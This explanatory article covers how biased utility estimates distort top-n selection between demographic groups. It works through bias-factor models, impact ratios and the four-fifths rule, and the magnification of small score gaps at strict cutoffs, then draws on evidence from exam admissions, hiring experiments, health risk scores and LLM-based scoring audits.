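# Biased Utility Estimates in Top-n Selection and the Case for Group Fairness Constraints

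## What is a top-n selection by utility, and what makes it biased between groups?

In top-n selection, a selector scores every candidate in a pool and takes the n with the highest scores. Employers use it to draw up interview shortlists, universities use it to fill places, and recruiting software does much the same when it shows recruiters the best-ranked profiles first. The score is an estimate of utility, the value a candidate would bring to the selector. If the scores are too low for one demographic group, the rule can pass over that group's stronger candidates for weaker ones from another group, even though it doesn't use group membership. Since the late 2010s, computer scientists have studied this problem mathematically, along with a possible remedy, the group constraint, which sets a minimum or maximum number of places for a group.

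### The pool, the score and the rule

Suppose N candidates compete for n places. Each candidate has a true utility, w, which is the value they would deliver if selected. Papers also call it latent utility, quality or potential, the last being the term used in Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (2018). For an executive it might be the revenue they would bring to the firm, and for a researcher their lifetime citation count, though Kleinberg and Raghavan warn that any such number is an imperfect proxy.

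The selector sees only a score, ŵ, which estimates the utility w. An assessor may assign the score by hand, a formula may compute it from grades and test results, or a model may predict it from the records of earlier candidates. In each case, the top-n rule sorts candidates by ŵ and keeps the first n. Much of the literature uses k for the number of places and calls this top-k selection, as in *Generalizing Fair Top-k Selection* (Cai, 2026).

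If the value of a selection is the sum of its members' true utilities, and the scores are exact (ŵ = w for everyone), then choosing the n highest scorers maximizes that value. Any other selection of n people leaves out someone in the top n and includes someone ranked lower. Swapping the two raises the total, or leaves it unchanged if they are tied. Repeating such swaps eventually produces the top n, so no other selection can have a higher total.

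This argument depends on two conditions. The value of a selection must be the sum of its members' individual values, which isn't true of a team whose members' skills complement one another. The order by score must also match the order by true utility. Only the order matters, so doubling every score would leave the selection unchanged. Even with noisy scores, the rule maximises the expected total as long as a higher score means a higher expected true utility regardless of the candidate's group, a condition that utility bias violates.

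Some selectors also care about the order of the people they pick. A recruiter, for example, reads a list from the top and may not reach the end. The survey *Fairness in Ranking* (Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich, 2022) describes a common weighting for such cases, which divides the score at place i by the base-2 logarithm of i + 1. The score in first place then counts in full, and the score in third place counts half.

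### The bias factor and a worked example

The simplest model of a biased score keeps one group's scores exact and shrinks the other group's by a constant. This is the form that Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2020) use in *Interventions for Ranking in the Presence of Implicit Bias*:

ŵ = w for candidates in group A

ŵ = β × w for candidates in group B, with β between 0 and 1

The constant β is the bias factor. At β = 1 the scores contain no bias, and at β = 0.7 the estimate for every member of group B is 30% below their true utility. Kleinberg and Raghavan, who introduced the model, divide by a β above 1 instead, so they would write the same bias as 1/0.7, or about 1.43. They chose a multiplicative error partly because it approximates the results of studies with human evaluators. Celis and colleagues cite research on managerial jobs in which people rated a woman as highly as a man only if she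 gave about double the proof of her ability, which corresponds to a bias factor of about 0.5. For people who belong to several disfavoured groups, Celis and colleagues multiply the factors, so someone with factors of 0.7 and 0.8 is estimated at 56% of their true utility.

Both papers present the model as one of implicit bias, the unconscious kind, but the arithmetic applies to any systematic error against a group.

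Now take ten candidates, five from each group, competing for four places, with β = 0.7.

| Candidate | Group | True utility | Estimated utility | Rank by true utility | Rank by estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A1 | A | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| B1 | B | 9 | 6.3 | 2 | 3 |
| A2 | A | 8 | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| B2 | B | 7 | 4.9 | 4 | 5 |
| A3 | A | 6 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| B3 | B | 5 | 3.5 | 6 | 7 |
| A4 | A | 4 | 4 | 7 | 6 |
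| B4 | B | 3 | 2.1 | 8 | 8 |
| A5 | A | 2 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| B5 | B | 1 | 0.7 | 10 | 10 |

The best four by true utility are A1, B1, A2 and B2, two from each group, with a total of 34. The top four by estimated utility are A1, A2, B1 and A3, three from A and one from B, with a true total of 33. B2, worth 7, loses the last place to A3, worth 6, because the selector estimates B2's utility at only 4.9.

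The selector cannot detect the mistake, because its own utility estimates add up to 30.3 for the selection it made and only 29.2 for the better one.

B2 keeps the fourth place as long as 7β is greater than 6, so a factor above about 0.86 does not change this selection. Below that point, group A takes three of the four places. If β falls below 4/9, B1 also drops behind A4, and the whole shortlist comes from group A, with a true total of 28. In larger selections, the group composition changes more gradually with β. *Markovian Search with Ex-Ante Constraints* (2025) reports a numerical study of algorithmic hiring with 20 places and the same factor of 0.7, in which a selector under no parity requirement would take, on average, ten more candidates from the majority group.

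Multiplying all of B's utilities by the same number doesn't change the order within B, so B1 still beats B2, who still beats B3. The rule therefore always picks the best people from each group, and the selected set can be wrong only in how many come from each. This matters a great deal for what can be done about the bias. *Subset Selection Based On Multiple Rankings in the Presence of Bias* (2023) treats selections that combine the preferences of many voters, where the same property holds. In that setting, adding candidates one at a time by observed value is optimal without bias, but it can produce a selection of low true utility when bias shrinks one group's observed values.

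A single constant cannot fully describe real errors in estimated utility. Kleinberg and Raghavan left out random error in individual estimates to keep their model simple, and an assessor might also underrate a group's strongest members by more than its weakest. *Bias in Evaluation Processes* (Celis, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) offers a richer model, which treats evaluation as an optimisation under limited information. Two parameters, one for the trade-off between resources and information and one for aversion to risk, determine how a distribution of true utility becomes a distribution of observed scores. If errors change the order of candidates within a group, selecting the right number from each group no longer guarantees selecting those with the highest true utility.

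### Selection rate and impact ratio

A group's selection rate is the share of its candidates who get a place. In the example, three of A's five candidates get a place, a rate of 60%, and one of B's five does, a rate of 20%. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group, so B's is 20/60, or one third. If the selector had ranked candidates by true utility, both groups' rates would have been 40% and B's impact ratio would have been 1.

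The ratio comes from US employment practice. In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination, and several other agencies adopted guidelines on how employers select staff. Under these guidelines (EEOC, 2024), the agencies generally regard a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, their term for a substantially different rate that disadvantages a group. The EEOC's *Questions & Answers* on the guidelines describes the threshold as a rule of thumb, not a legal definition, and includes cases where it wrongly indicates adverse impact and cases where it misses it.

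Suppose an employer picks three men and one woman from 20 men and 10 women. The ratio of women's selection rate to men's is two thirds, but the agencies would draw no conclusion from so few selections. The same reasoning applies to four places among ten candidates, where moving one place from A3 to B2 would raise the ratio from one third to 1. Conversely, the agencies would find adverse impact if a screen on arrest records rejected 10% of Hispanic applicants and 4% of others nationwide. The pass rates of 90% and 96% give a ratio of about 0.94, well above the threshold, but the figures cover the whole country and Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to fail the screen.

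The EEOC is close to withdrawing the guidelines, and the proposed rescission has gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The ratio measures how unevenly a selection falls on two groups, whatever the guidelines' legal status.

### Different scores, wrong scores and unfair outcomes

A low impact ratio shows only that the groups were selected at different rates. If the ten candidates compete for three places instead of four and the selector ranks them by their true utilities, it takes A1, B1 and A2. The selection rates are then 40% for group A and 20% for group B, so the impact ratio is one half, well under four fifths, even though the ranking contains no error.

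The ratio can also be 1 when the scores are badly off. Suppose group B is stronger, with true utilities of 14.3, 11.4, 8.6, 5.7 and 2.9. Multiplying these by 0.7 gives scores of 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, the same as A's. Each group then gets two of the four places, so the ratio is 1, even though three of the best four candidates by true utility are from B.

People arguing about selection often conflate the claims that the scores differ between groups, that the scores are wrong for one group, and that the outcome is unfair. Each claim needs a different kind of support.

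The score gap is a difference in scores between groups, which anyone who holds the scores can check. In the ten-candidate table, the mean estimate is 6 for A and 3.5 for B. Zehlike and colleagues give a real example from the mathematics section of the 2015 SAT, the US college admission test, where the mean was 428 for Black test-takers, 457 for Latino, 534 for white and 598 for Asian test-takers.

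Nobody observes true utility at the moment of selection, so a selector who has only the scores cannot tell how much of a gap between groups is real. In the table, B's true mean is 5, which means that 1 point of the 2.5-point gap is real and 1.5 are error. Zehlike and colleagues set out two opposite assumptions that a selector could make, both taken from work by Friedler and colleagues. "What you see is what you get" is the assumption that the scores are nearly accurate, while "we are all equal" attributes every difference between the groups' distributions to faulty observation. Both would be wrong for the table, since the first implies that all 2.5 points are real and the second implies that all of them are error.

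Kleinberg and Raghavan assume something like "equal" in their model by drawing both groups' potentials from one distribution. They argue that in many settings the underlying differences appear small compared with the effects of bias, and that a formal analysis should begin with identical groups anyway. That is reasonable for a theorem, but whether the groups differ for a particular employer is an empirical question. The evidence is one-sided because the employer can compare scores with later performance only for the people it hired.

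In an example from the survey, four men and four women apply to college, and each has a score that adds up their school grades and two SAT results. The top four are three men and one woman, which again gives an impact ratio of one third. Replacing the lowest-scoring of the three men, who has 10 points, with the next woman, who has 8, lowers the total score from 47 to 45. This reduces the quality of the selection by two points if the scores are right, but improves it if the women's scores are more than a fifth below their true utility and the men's are exact.

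Judging the outcome unfair requires a standard of fairness as well as the facts, which is why Zehlike and colleagues write that fairness is "never purely technical". Someone who thinks a contest is fair when the best qualified win will object to A3 getting B2's place, but not to the correct three-place selection. Someone who wants selection to offset unequal chances earlier in life may object even to selection by exact scores. Racial and class inequalities in childhood, to which people often attribute the SAT gap, can leave real differences in preparation that no applicant chose.

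### Taking group membership out of the rule

Hiding group membership from the selector, a common proposal, changes nothing in the worked example because the rule never used it. Sorting the ten estimates without the group column selects the same four people, at the same rates of 60% and 20%. The 30% reduction is already in the estimates.

Hiding the group can help at an earlier stage, when candidates are assessed. If an assessor marks candidates down on seeing a name, removing the names may bring β closer to 1. It will not help where the error has another source. Zehlike and colleagues describe "fairness-through-blindness" as a rule that bars sensitive attributes such as race and gender from affecting the outcome directly but still lets them act through proxies, meaning other data that vary with group membership. They quote an argument by Khan and colleagues that SAT scores overstate the college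 potential of students who can afford a lot of test preparation and understate that of students without access to it. This can happen even if the people marking the test don't know which students are which.

The most direct correction is to divide group B's estimates by 0.7, which would restore the true order of all ten candidates. Blindness also rules this out, because the selector has to know who belongs to group B.

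## How does a modest gap in scores become a large gap among those selected?

Ranking everyone by the same score gives everyone the same cutoff, the score of the last candidate selected. When places are scarce, this cutoff is far above the average, so a small difference between two groups' average scores becomes a large difference between their selection rates. This happens whether the score gap comes from biased estimates or real differences in utility.

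### Why a high cutoff magnifies a difference in means

Suppose groups A and B are the same size, and the scores in each follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. A's mean is 0.3 and B's is 0. The two curves share 88% of their area, and if we pick one candidate at random from each group, the one from B has the higher score 42% of the time.

The cutoff is always 0.3 further above B's mean than above A's. How much this lowers B's selection rate depends on how high the cutoff is. On a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, 50% of scores lie above 0 and 38% lie above 0.3, so raising the cutoff from 0 to 0.3 removes about a quarter of the people who would have passed. But only 2.3% of scores lie above 2 and 1.1% above 2.3, so raising it from 2 to 2.3 removes more than half.

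To find the selection rates, let s be the share of the whole pool that gets a place, n/N. In a large pool, the common cutoff c is the number that satisfies

s = ½ × [1 − Φ(c − 0.3)] + ½ × [1 − Φ(c)]

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The first bracket is A's selection rate, the second is B's, and B's divided by A's is the impact ratio. There is no neat expression for c, but trial and error in a spreadsheet works: guess c, compute the right-hand side with the NORM.S.DIST function, and raise the guess if the result is too big. For other groups, replace each ½ with the group's share of the pool, and put (c − mean) / standard deviation inside each Φ.

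| Share of pool selected | Cutoff | A's selection rate | B's selection rate | Impact ratio | B's share of places |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | −1.15 | 92.6% | 87.4% | 0.94 | 49% |
| 50% | 0.15 | 56.0% | 44.0% | 0.79 | 44% |
| 10% | 1.45 | 12.6% | 7.4% | 0.59 | 37% |
| 1% | 2.50 | 1.38% | 0.62% | 0.45 | 31% |
| 0.1% | 3.27 | 0.147% | 0.053% | 0.36 | 27% |

With the same 0.3 gap, a selector who takes 90% of the pool easily passes the four-fifths test, one who takes 50% narrowly fails it, and one who takes 1% fails it badly. At 90%, the gap is magnified among the people rejected, with B's candidates 1.7 times as likely as A's to be turned down. The screen on arrest records followed the same pattern.

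Moon, Tamura and Guha (2026), in *The Accuracy Trap*, derive a general rule for normal scores. If the gap between the means is Δ standard deviations and the cutoff is t, the ratio of A's selection rate to B's grows roughly in proportion to e^(t × Δ) once t is large. This is because the ratio of A candidates to B candidates rises with the score. With a gap of 0.3, each extra standard deviation multiplies that ratio by e^0.3, or about 1.35, taking it from 1.74 at a score of 2 to 2.35 at a score of 3. The effect is limited because the cutoff climbs slowly as places become scarcer. Reducing the places from 1% of the pool to 0.1% raises the cutoff by less than 0.8 standard deviations.

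The gap between the selection rates, measured in percentage points, shrinks as places get scarcer, from 12 points in the 50% row to less than one in the 1% row. Moon and colleagues argue that the ratio is the better measure because when hardly anyone gets a place, every difference in points is small however the places are shared out. The ratio is better for describing who ends up in the selection, since B's share of the places follows directly from it. For a single candidate from B, the difference in points may be more informative.

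The gap also widens in two sets of risk scores, where the people with the highest scores would get help first. In a model built on US cancer registry data, the mean predicted risk of dying of breast cancer within five years was 0.418 for Black patients and 0.325 for white patients. A cutoff at the top 5% selects 8.8% of the Black patients and 4.5% of the white patients, so a mean risk 29% higher becomes a selection rate nearly twice as high. If the predictions are sound, a system for treating the sickest first should produce this difference, so magnification alone doesn't prove unfairness. The other scores covered 583 families in Toronto's child welfare system, with means of 0.443 in the inner city and 0.385 further out. The top 5% included 9.1% of inner-city families and 3.2% of the others, but the top 5% is only 29 families, so the threefold ratio is rough.

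The "trap" in the title concerns accuracy. The impact ratio at the cutoff depends on the gap in standard deviations of the score, and random error that affects both groups equally makes that gap smaller. Suppose the 0.3 gap is a real difference in utility, and the scores have a correlation of only 0.5 with utility within each group. The score gap is then 0.15, and the impact ratio at the top 1% is 0.67 instead of 0.45. More accurate scores would therefore lower the ratio. But noise is a poor way to help group B, because it also makes the selector miss the best candidates in both groups.

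### When the spread differs

Selection rates can differ even if the groups have the same mean. If both means are 0, but group A has a standard deviation of 1.2 and group B has one of 1, A has more very high scores and more very low ones. If the selector takes half the pool, the rates are equal. At the top 10%, B's impact ratio is 0.66, and at the top 1% it is 0.31. If the selector takes 90% of the pool, A has the lower rate, with an impact ratio of 0.96.

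Emelianov, Gast and colleagues (2020) prove in *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* that, for any two groups with normal scores and equal means, the group with the wider spread has the higher selection rate when fewer than half the candidates get places, and the lower rate when more than half do. In their model, both groups have the same distribution of true utility, and one group's scores spread more widely only because the selector estimates that group's utility less accurately.

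At a high enough cutoff, a difference in spread affects selection rates more than a difference in means. A 20% wider standard deviation has a smaller effect than the 0.3 gap in means at the top 10%, but a larger one at the top 1%. The two differences can also have opposite effects. If B's mean is 0.3 below A's but its standard deviation is 1.2 against A's 1, B has a lower selection rate when the cutoff is looser than the top 6.7%, and a higher rate when it is stricter, despite B's lower mean.

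### India's engineering entrance exam

The Indian Institutes of Technology (IITs), the country's most prestigious engineering schools, admit undergraduates by a national exam, called IIT-JEE until the early 2010s and JEE Advanced today. In 2011, 468,280 people took it, of whom 108,653 (23.2%) were women. Celis and colleagues report that 926 of the 9,627 candidates admitted were women, which gives an impact ratio of 0.35. But 9,627 was the number of seats available, according to the organisers' report, IIT Kanpur's *Main Report and Tables* (2011). It shows that 8,361 men and 926 women got seats, or 2.3% of the men who sat the exam and 0.85% of the women, which makes the impact ratio about 0.37.

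This selection used several lists with different cutoffs instead of a single top-n ranking. IIT Kanpur describes a common merit list of 9,618 people and separate lists for reserved seats, with cutoffs 10% lower for the Other Backward Classes and 50% lower for Scheduled Castes, Scheduled Tribes and people with disabilities. The first three are official categories of disadvantaged castes and communities. Candidates' decisions also affected the result, since 720 of the 13,196 who qualified never submitted a list of the courses they wanted.

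The IITs released the 2009 scores in response to a Right to Information request. Men averaged 30.79 points (standard deviation 51.80) and women averaged 21.24 (standard deviation 39.27). The difference in means is about a fifth of a standard deviation, smaller than the gap in the worked example. Celis and colleagues fitted a distribution to each group's scores, found that the two differ on less than 8% of their probability mass, and call them very similar.

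The qualification rates were much less similar. Dinamalar's *Boys surmount girls in IIT-JEE* (2009) reports that 3.13% of male candidates and 1.07% of female candidates qualified that year, which gives an impact ratio of 0.34. A gap of about two percentage points would be small in a comparison of whole distributions, but here it is about two thirds of the men's rate. Men had both a higher mean score and a wider spread, and both favour men when there are so few places.

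The formula for normal scores is badly wrong for this exam. Celis and colleagues estimate that a candidate needed about 170 points to get in. If scores were normally distributed with the 2009 means and standard deviations, 0.36% of men and 0.008% of women would score above that, an impact ratio of 0.02. The real scores have a far longer upper tail, and the top score, 424, is more than seven standard deviations above the men's mean.

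We can't tell from these figures whether the scores are biased. They would be the same if the women who sat the exam were on average less well prepared for an IIT, if the exam understated how well they would do there, or if both were true. To find out, someone would have to follow the students and check whether men and women with equal scores later did equally well. In one simulation, Celis and colleagues treat the scores as accurate, and in another they treat them as too low for women.

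The gap is narrower in recent results, where the cutoff is much less selective. According to JEE (Advanced) (2026), 33.6% of men and 24.9% of women qualified, an impact ratio of 0.74. Nearly a third of all candidates qualified, compared with fewer than 3% in 2009, and that difference would raise the ratio even if scores had not changed. But the pool of candidates has also changed. Only the top 250,000 in a preliminary exam may now take JEE (Advanced), according to Careers360, so it isn't possible to say how much of the narrowing comes from the cutoff.

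Women are still scarce at the very top. They made up 22.6% of the candidates in 2026, so if their scores had the same distribution as men's, the best-placed woman would on average have come fourth or fifth, but she came 77th. However, one person's rank is an unreliable measure. The best-placed woman the year before came 16th, according to IIT Kanpur's *JEE Advanced 2025 results* (2025).

### Small gaps in an ordered list

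When the order of a list matters, a gap can grow even if nobody is left out. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, imagine a website that shows employers six applicants for a software engineering job. Each applicant's relevance is the share of employers who would find them suitable. The three men have relevances of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and the three women 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75, so ranking by relevance puts all the men above all the women.

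Singh and Joachims estimate exposure, the attention an applicant gets at each place, with the usual logarithmic discount, 1/log(1 + place). With base-2 logarithms, the calculation is:

| Place | Applicant | Relevance | Exposure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Man | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 2 | Man | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 3 | Man | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 4 | Woman | 0.77 | 0.43 |
| 5 | Woman | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| 6 | Woman | 0.75 | 0.36 |

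The men's average exposure is 0.71 and the women's is 0.39, which is 45% less. Singh and Joachims say 30% less, which does not follow from their formula. A different logarithm base would not explain the discrepancy, because it multiplies every exposure by the same number. They may have meant the difference between the two averages, which is 0.32 in base 2. Either way, a 4% difference in average relevance has become a much larger difference in exposure.

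The women would get 45% less exposure whether their relevance trailed by 0.001 or by 0.5, because exposure depends only on rank order. A tiny bias can therefore cause this loss if the candidates are close together. Singh and Joachims point out that the 0.03 gap in their example could come from 3% of employers being biased against women. If an employer interviewed only the top three, no woman would get an interview.

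Alternating men and women, with a man first, would cut the women's shortfall to 25%. The list's total relevance to employers, weighted by exposure, would fall by less than 0.2%.

### Why average score gaps can mislead an audit

Auditors often test a scoring system for bias by comparing groups' average scores. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?*, checked whether these comparisons predict who gets selected. They had ten open-weight language models score candidates in two tasks, then simulated many rounds of top-n selection from small pools.

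In the résumé task, a model judged whether a candidate suited one of four jobs, and the candidate's score was the probability the model gave to "yes". The researchers varied the names on the résumés to indicate gender and one of four racial or ethnic groups, and each pool held one candidate from each of the eight combinations. In the essay task, the models graded English essays by native speakers and by learners from ten parts of Asia. The comparison groups were white men for the résumés and native speakers for the essays.

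For each group and model, Cyberey and colleagues compared several measures of bias in the scores with the actual gap in selection rates, once for all candidates and once for qualified candidates only. These are the correlations when each pool had one place to fill:

| Measure of bias | Résumés, all | Résumés, qualified | Essays, all | Essays, qualified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average score gap | 0.13 | −0.02 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
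| Jensen–Shannon divergence | −0.19 | 0.48 | 0.79 | −0.19 |
| Earth mover's distance | −0.09 | −0.06 | 0.86 | 0.48 |
| Rank-biserial correlation | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

(The Jensen–Shannon divergence and the earth mover's distance both measure how far apart two whole distributions are.)

The average score gap predicted the selection gap well for essays but very poorly for résumés, where the correlation never rose above 0.19, even as the number of places increased from one to five. According to Cyberey and colleagues, the likely reason is that the essay grades had a fairly balanced distribution, while the résumé scores had a long tail of very low values. Candidates in that tail lower their group's average but would not be selected anyway, since the places go to whoever is slightly ahead among the high scorers.

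A group with a lower average score can still get every place. Suppose there are two places, group A's three candidates score 0.99, 0.99 and 0.60, and group B's three all score 0.98. A gets both places, but an audit of average scores would find a bias against A, because its average is only 0.86 and B's is 0.98.

The rank-biserial correlation uses only the order of the candidates. Across all possible pairs with one candidate from each group, it is the share in which A's candidate ranks higher minus the share in which B's does. In the small example, A's candidate ranks higher in six of the nine pairs and B's in three, so the correlation is 0.33 in A's favour, the same direction as the selection. As expected, it predicts selection better, since top-n selection also depends only on order. When Cyberey and colleagues ranked the ten models by fairness on the résumé task, the usual measures often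 rated models with larger selection gaps as fairer than models with smaller ones.

The models date from 2023 and 2024 and are far behind today's, so the experiment is better evidence about the measures than about how biased current systems are. Even the rank-biserial correlation is limited, because it counts pairs at the bottom of the ranking as much as pairs near the cutoff. For the two bell curves with means 0.3 apart, it stays at 0.17 however many places there are, while the impact ratio falls from 0.94 to 0.36 as places become fewer. An auditor who knows how many people the system will select can compute the selection rates at that cutoff. If the number of places may change, Moon and colleagues recommend reporting the ratio of selection rates across a range of plausible cutoffs.

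## Why do estimated utilities differ between groups?

Two groups' scores can differ for five main reasons. Evaluators may give one group lower marks for the same merit, or the score may measure something other than the quality the selector wants. A model trained on past decisions may reproduce their bias, and a test may be less accurate for one group. The groups may also differ in the quality itself, often because their members had unequal chances to develop it. Several of these causes can affect the same selection, and they need different remedies.

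### Evaluators who mark down equal merit

In the 1990s, women who applied to the Swedish Medical Research Council for postdoctoral fellowships succeeded less than half as often as men. Wennerås and Wold went to court to get the reviewers' score sheets, and *Nepotism and sexism in peer-review* (1997) analyses all 114 applications from 1995. Five reviewers had scored each applicant from 0 to 4 for competence, method and relevance, and multiplied the three scores. Women averaged between 5% and 10% less than men on each, and once multiplied, their final scores were 19% lower. The council gave fellowships to 16 of the 62 men and 4 of the 52 women, an impact ratio of 0.30.

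To check whether the women had achieved less, Wennerås and Wold added up each applicant's publications, weighting every paper by its journal's impact factor (roughly, how often other researchers cite an average paper in that journal in a year). They then used regression to compare men and women with equal publication records, allowing for field, education, university and committee. Men still scored 0.21 points higher for competence, compared with a raw gap of 0.25. Each extra impact point was worth only 0.0033 competence points, so a woman needed about 64 more impact points to close the gap, equivalent to three papers in *Nature* or *Science*. Because the average applicant had 40 impact points, Wennerås and Wold concluded that a woman had to be 2.5 times as productive as the average man to get the same score.

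The multiple is so large because the reviewers gave publications very little weight. Forty impact points added just 0.13 to a competence score that started at 2.09. On the reviewers' scale, 0.21 points is about 9% of the men's average, which corresponds to a bias factor of about 0.91, not 0.4. Knowing a committee member raised the score by slightly more, 0.22 points.

The regression can't rule out that reviewers saw real differences that don't show up in publication records. Later Swedish evidence is also inconsistent. In a later round of applications to the same council, women leading projects scored about 10% higher than comparable men, although applicants with ties to a reviewer still had an advantage. Holst and Hägg (2017, *Positive bias for European men in peer reviewed applications for faculty position*) updated the analysis at the Karolinska Institutet, a Swedish medical university,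 and reported a bias in favor of European men.

Correspondence experiments avoid the problem of unseen differences by using fictitious applicants. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest US companies. They aimed to send each job four pairs of applications, each pair with one distinctively Black name and one distinctively white name, and they assigned education and work history at random. Employers contacted roughly 25% of the applicants with white names and 23% of those with Black names, a gap of 2.1 percentage points that is far too large for chance to explain in a sample this size.

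The impact ratio is about 0.92, so this gap would pass the four-fifths rule, even though the names were randomly assigned and are its only plausible cause. The ratio is high partly because these employers contacted so many people. If scores are normally distributed, contact rates of 25% and 23% imply that employers marked Black applicants down by about 0.07 standard deviations. If they had contacted only the top 1%, the same markdown would have produced an impact ratio of about 0.83.

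Earlier US experiments found larger gaps. *Meta-Analysis of Field Experiments Shows No Change in Racial Discrimination in Hiring* (Quillian, Pager and colleagues, 2017) combined 24 studies since 1989, in which white applicants received 36% more callbacks than Black applicants and 24% more than Latino applicants. The gap between white and Black applicants had not narrowed in 25 years. A later analysis of six countries also found no overall change, although discrimination fell in France from a very high level (Northwestern University, *Racial discrimination in hiring remains a persistent problem*, 2023). *The cyclicality of hiring discrimination* (Lippens, 2025) reanalysed experiments with over 1.4 million applications and found that discrimination rises with unemployment. Higher cutoffs may be part of the reason, since employers with more applicants per job can be more selective, which magnifies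 the effect of even a constant markdown.

No single bias factor would describe all employers. In the experiment by Kline and colleagues, the most discriminatory fifth of companies accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. In *A Discrimination Report Card* (2023), the same economists graded 97 of the companies and estimated an average gap in contact rates of 24% at those with the worst grade and 3% at those with the best. Gaps were smaller at companies where calls to applicants came from fewer phone numbers, which suggests that centralised hiring may help reduce them.

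The evidence on gender is much more mixed. Kline and colleagues found no average difference between male and female names, though some companies favoured men and others favoured women. *Getting a Foot in the Door* (Park and Oh, 2025) found no significant overall gap across 37 US experiments, but the results varied by occupation. *On the trajectory of discrimination* (Schaerer, du Plessis and colleagues, 2023) combined 85 experiments from 1976 to 2020. It found that employers' earlier preference for men in male-dominated and mixed jobs had disappeared by 2009 and may have reversed slightly since. Discrimination against men in typically female jobs had not changed.

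Experiments on academic hiring have produced opposing results. In *Science faculty's subtle gender biases favor male students* (2012), Moss-Racusin and colleagues asked 127 scientists to rate an application for a laboratory manager's job, with either a man's or a woman's name on it. The scientists rated the man more competent and more hireable. In *Are STEM Faculty Biased Against Female Applicants?*, Honeycutt and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same materials and more faculty, and found a smaller bias, this time in favour of women.

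Williams and Ceci (2015), in *National hiring experiments reveal 2:1 faculty preference for women*, tested the preferences of 873 faculty members in biology, economics, engineering and psychology for assistant professor candidates. Given descriptions of an equally qualified man and woman with similar family circumstances, 67.3% ranked the woman first. Male economists were the exception, with no clear preference. WISELI's *Commentary & Media Coverage* collects responses from scholars, some of whom ask whether the design produced the result. Most participants read short descriptions of invented candidates, and a real committee might behave differently. To check whether people were just trying to look unprejudiced, Williams and Ceci had 127 faculty members rate a single candidate each, and the preference for women remained. However, Ceci and Williams (2015), in *Women have substantial advantage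 in STEM faculty hiring*, found that the preference did not extend to women competing against more accomplished men.

In *Exploring gender bias in six key domains of academic science*, Kahn, Ceci and Williams (2023) reviewed two decades of research on tenure-track academics. They began with opposing views on how much bias there was. They concluded that women had an advantage in hiring and were at parity with men in US grant funding, journal acceptances and recommendation letters, but faced bias in teaching ratings and salaries. A bias factor estimated in Sweden in 1995 is therefore a poor guide to faculty hiring in the US today.

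### Scores that measure the wrong thing

Many US health systems use risk scores to choose patients for care management programmes, which offer extra help to people with complex needs. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a widely used commercial score at a large teaching hospital, with data from 2013 to 2015. The software predicted the cost of each patient's care, and the hospital treated high predicted cost as a sign of high need. The hospital automatically identified patients scoring above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

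The scores predicted cost about equally well for both races but underestimated Black patients' need relative to white patients'. Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score, and near the automatic cutoff they had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. This happened because Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than equally ill white patients, a difference Obermeyer and colleagues attribute largely to unequal access to care and unequal treatment within it.

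To measure the effect on selection, the researchers simulated replacing white patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual health, which a hospital would have to predict. When the researchers trained a model to predict chronic conditions, Black patients made up 26.7% of the top 3%, compared with 14.1% for a similar model trained to predict cost.

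The software's manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. The manufacturer and the researchers tried a score that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which removed 84% of the excess illness among Black patients at equal scores. In October 2019, New York's insurance and health regulators told UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary sold the software, to stop using it unless the company could show that the software did not discriminate.

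Employers can make the same mistake. Suppose a firm wants people who do good work but trains its model to predict how long they stay. If the firm has treated one group badly and people in that group tend to leave early, the model will underrate new applicants from the group, however well they would work.

### Models trained on biased choices

Developers who can't measure utility directly often train a ranking model on people's past choices. A recruiting site, for example, might treat a click on a profile as evidence that the candidate is suitable. If recruiters click less often on equally suitable candidates from group B, the model will give that group lower scores, even without an explicit rule to do so.

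In *The Impact of Group Membership Bias on the Quality and Fairness*, Vardasbi, de Rijke and colleagues (2024) describe biased clicks with the same kind of bias factor as before, where the chance that a user finds someone attractive is β times the chance that the person is relevant. They took datasets of relevance scores, treated those scores as true, and multiplied one group's scores by a factor averaging 0.8 or 0.6. They measured ranking quality with NDCG, which gives more weight to the top places and equals 1 for an ideal list.

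On one Yahoo search dataset, ranking by the reduced values lowered NDCG from 1 to 0.987 with a factor of 0.8, and to 0.885 with a factor of 0.6. The bias also worsened results on searches outside the training data, where a neural network trained on the true values scored 0.649 and networks trained on the biased values scored 0.615 and 0.580. Vardasbi and colleagues added the bias themselves, so these figures measure its effects, not how large it is among real recruiters. Finding out how much bias a particular system has learned requires a direct audit.

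Biased estimates can also undermine a fairness rule that distributes exposure according to estimated merit. For example, a ranking of four equally relevant applicants, two from each group, might give both groups about the same exposure. If employers click more on group A's applicants, the system will estimate their merit as higher and move them up. The new ranking satisfies the rule but gives group A too much exposure, and the resulting extra clicks can reinforce the bias.

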